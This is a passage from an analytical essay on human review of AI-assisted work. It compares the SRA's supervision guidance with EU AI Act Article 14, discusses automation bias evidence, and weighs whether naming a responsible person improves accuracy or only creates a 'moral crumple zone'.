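Suppose that out of 1,000 AI-assisted reports, 20 contain invented references and 100 contain bad reasoning from sound references. If outsiders expose half of the first group and 2% of the second, the public will hear about ten reports with invented references and two with bad reasoning. Invented references will look five times as common as bad reasoning, when they are a fifth as common. A company that designed its review checkpoints around news coverage would then buy a citation checker and overlook the more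 common problem of bad reasoning.

Confidential work hardly appears in this record. Nobody outside the company will read the recommendation to buy 2,000 chairs from supplier B, and B has no reason to complain because it won the order. Suppliers A and C might wonder why they lost, but they can't see the £80 figure.

Confirming that references exist is the easiest check, so a missed invented reference can suggest that the harder checks didn't happen either. That suspicion is reasonable for KPMG's report, where many claims failed along with their references, but it is less convincing for scientific papers. GPTZero found hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and three or more expert reviewers had read each one, according to Fortune (2026). Those reviewers may have concentrated on methods and results and ignored the reference list, so the missed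 citations are little evidence of how well they judged the research.

### Having a reviewer and having a review that works

The SRA's guidance and the EU's AI Act both call for more than a person's presence when AI output is reviewed, but neither specifies what share of errors the reviewer must catch.

The SRA added a short passage on AI to its supervision guidance, *Effective supervision*, on 12 June 2026. Output produced with AI must get "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and an authorised person, such as a solicitor, must keep ultimate responsibility for the service. The guidance describes having supervision arrangements as "necessary but not sufficient", because they also have to work.

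The guidance is fairly specific about what this means for people:

- For advice and transactions, a supervisor may need to see only the final product. In more complex work, the supervisor needs enough sight of the matter as it develops, which is close to asking for a midpoint review.
- For low-risk, standardised work, the supervisor can check a small sample, but it must include work that the junior did not ask them to look at. This resembles a random audit of the cases that an AI rates as safe.
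- A firm should consider how many people one supervisor can really oversee. If there are too many, supervision may come to rely on formal processes instead of meaningful oversight.

Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* describes an arrangement that fails this standard, in which a solicitor with their own caseload supervises ten paralegals but reviews their work only every few months.

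One of the guidance's fictional examples could have been about AI. A firm gives six paralegals a detailed template for advising clients on new leases from one housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't realise that they should read the leases. The supervising partner never samples the advice, and more than five years pass before anyone notices that it is wrong. As with the £80 chairs, the document was well written, but nobody had read a condition in the source.

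The guidance gives no figure for how many AI drafts a solicitor can review in a day, and no method for a firm to show that its review finds errors. The SRA can take enforcement action over a serious failure of supervision even if no client has come to harm. But it would judge whether the firm's arrangements were adequate, and a firm could defend them without having measured how well they work.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but the chair purchase would not normally be covered. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires providers to enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article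 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| | SRA guidance | Article 14 |
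|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The law firm and the supervising solicitor | The provider of the AI system, with further duties for its user under Article 26 |
| Does a person have to check every output? | Not always, since a sample can be enough for low-risk work | No, but people must be able to override any output |
| Does the review have to work? | Yes, supervision must be effective in practice | The design must make effective oversight possible |
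| Required catch rate | None | None |

A hospital or employer could do everything Article 14 describes and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The trained doctors in the Qazi trial were free to ignore the AI's advice but still did much worse when it was wrong. In Skitka's second cockpit experiment, teaching people about automation bias only partly helped.

The article is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either person can block the action, so this should stop more false matches than a single reviewer would, as long as they don't both defer to the AI.

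Many companies would struggle to prove that their oversight exists, let alone that it works. Ethisphere points out that users must show evidence that they meet their duties, rather than policy documents, but only 15% of the organisations it studied require staff to document AI-assisted work. Records would at least let an auditor check a sample of that work.

### Somebody to answer for it

Both the courts and the SRA insist that a person be responsible. An AI system has no legal personality, so a client can't sue it and a regulator can't discipline it. If nobody answers for the advice, the client bears the whole loss from a mistake. This argument holds even if the responsible person catches few errors.

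Requiring a named person to sign off can also reduce errors indirectly, by giving someone with authority a reason to improve the pipeline. Suppose the head of purchasing catches only 20% of flawed recommendations at the final review, so 80 out of 100 get through. Because they must answer for wrong orders, they insist on an earlier check of every price against its source, which stops 60 of the 100. If the final review still catches 20% of the other 40, then 32 get through.

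The rules are meant to keep this responsibility with senior lawyers. Under the SRA's code, solicitors who manage others "remain accountable for the work carried out through them", and its warning notice applies this to false citations from junior staff. City AM's *Watchdog takes aim at lawyers blaming juniors for AI blunders* presents the notice as a rebuke to senior lawyers who blame their juniors. If partners can't blame trainees, they have more reason to give them time to check their work.

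The main objection is that the named person may take the blame without being able to prevent the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame for failures of a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer with two minutes for each recommendation and no access to the price lists is in that position. The company can point to the signature after a bad order, and has less reason to fix the extraction step that caused it.

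The little experimental evidence available fits the objection. In Liu and Wu's trial, telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Court cases involving false citations have also continued despite well-publicised penalties, which suggests that fear of punishment isn't enough, although they don't show how many more false citations there would have been without the penalties.

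Much of this disagreement is about who should be held responsible. The argument for accountability is strongest when that person can change the pipeline, hire more reviewers or refuse to let the AI produce more than people can check. The objection applies mainly to the person at the end of the queue, who can do none of those things. In the chair purchase, this favours holding the head of purchasing responsible rather than the clerk who clicks "approve".

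Even the head of purchasing could have the wrong incentives. If the company judges them only by the bad orders that come to light, their record looks best when nobody audits. The company could instead judge them on whether they run regular audits and on the catch rate those audits measure.
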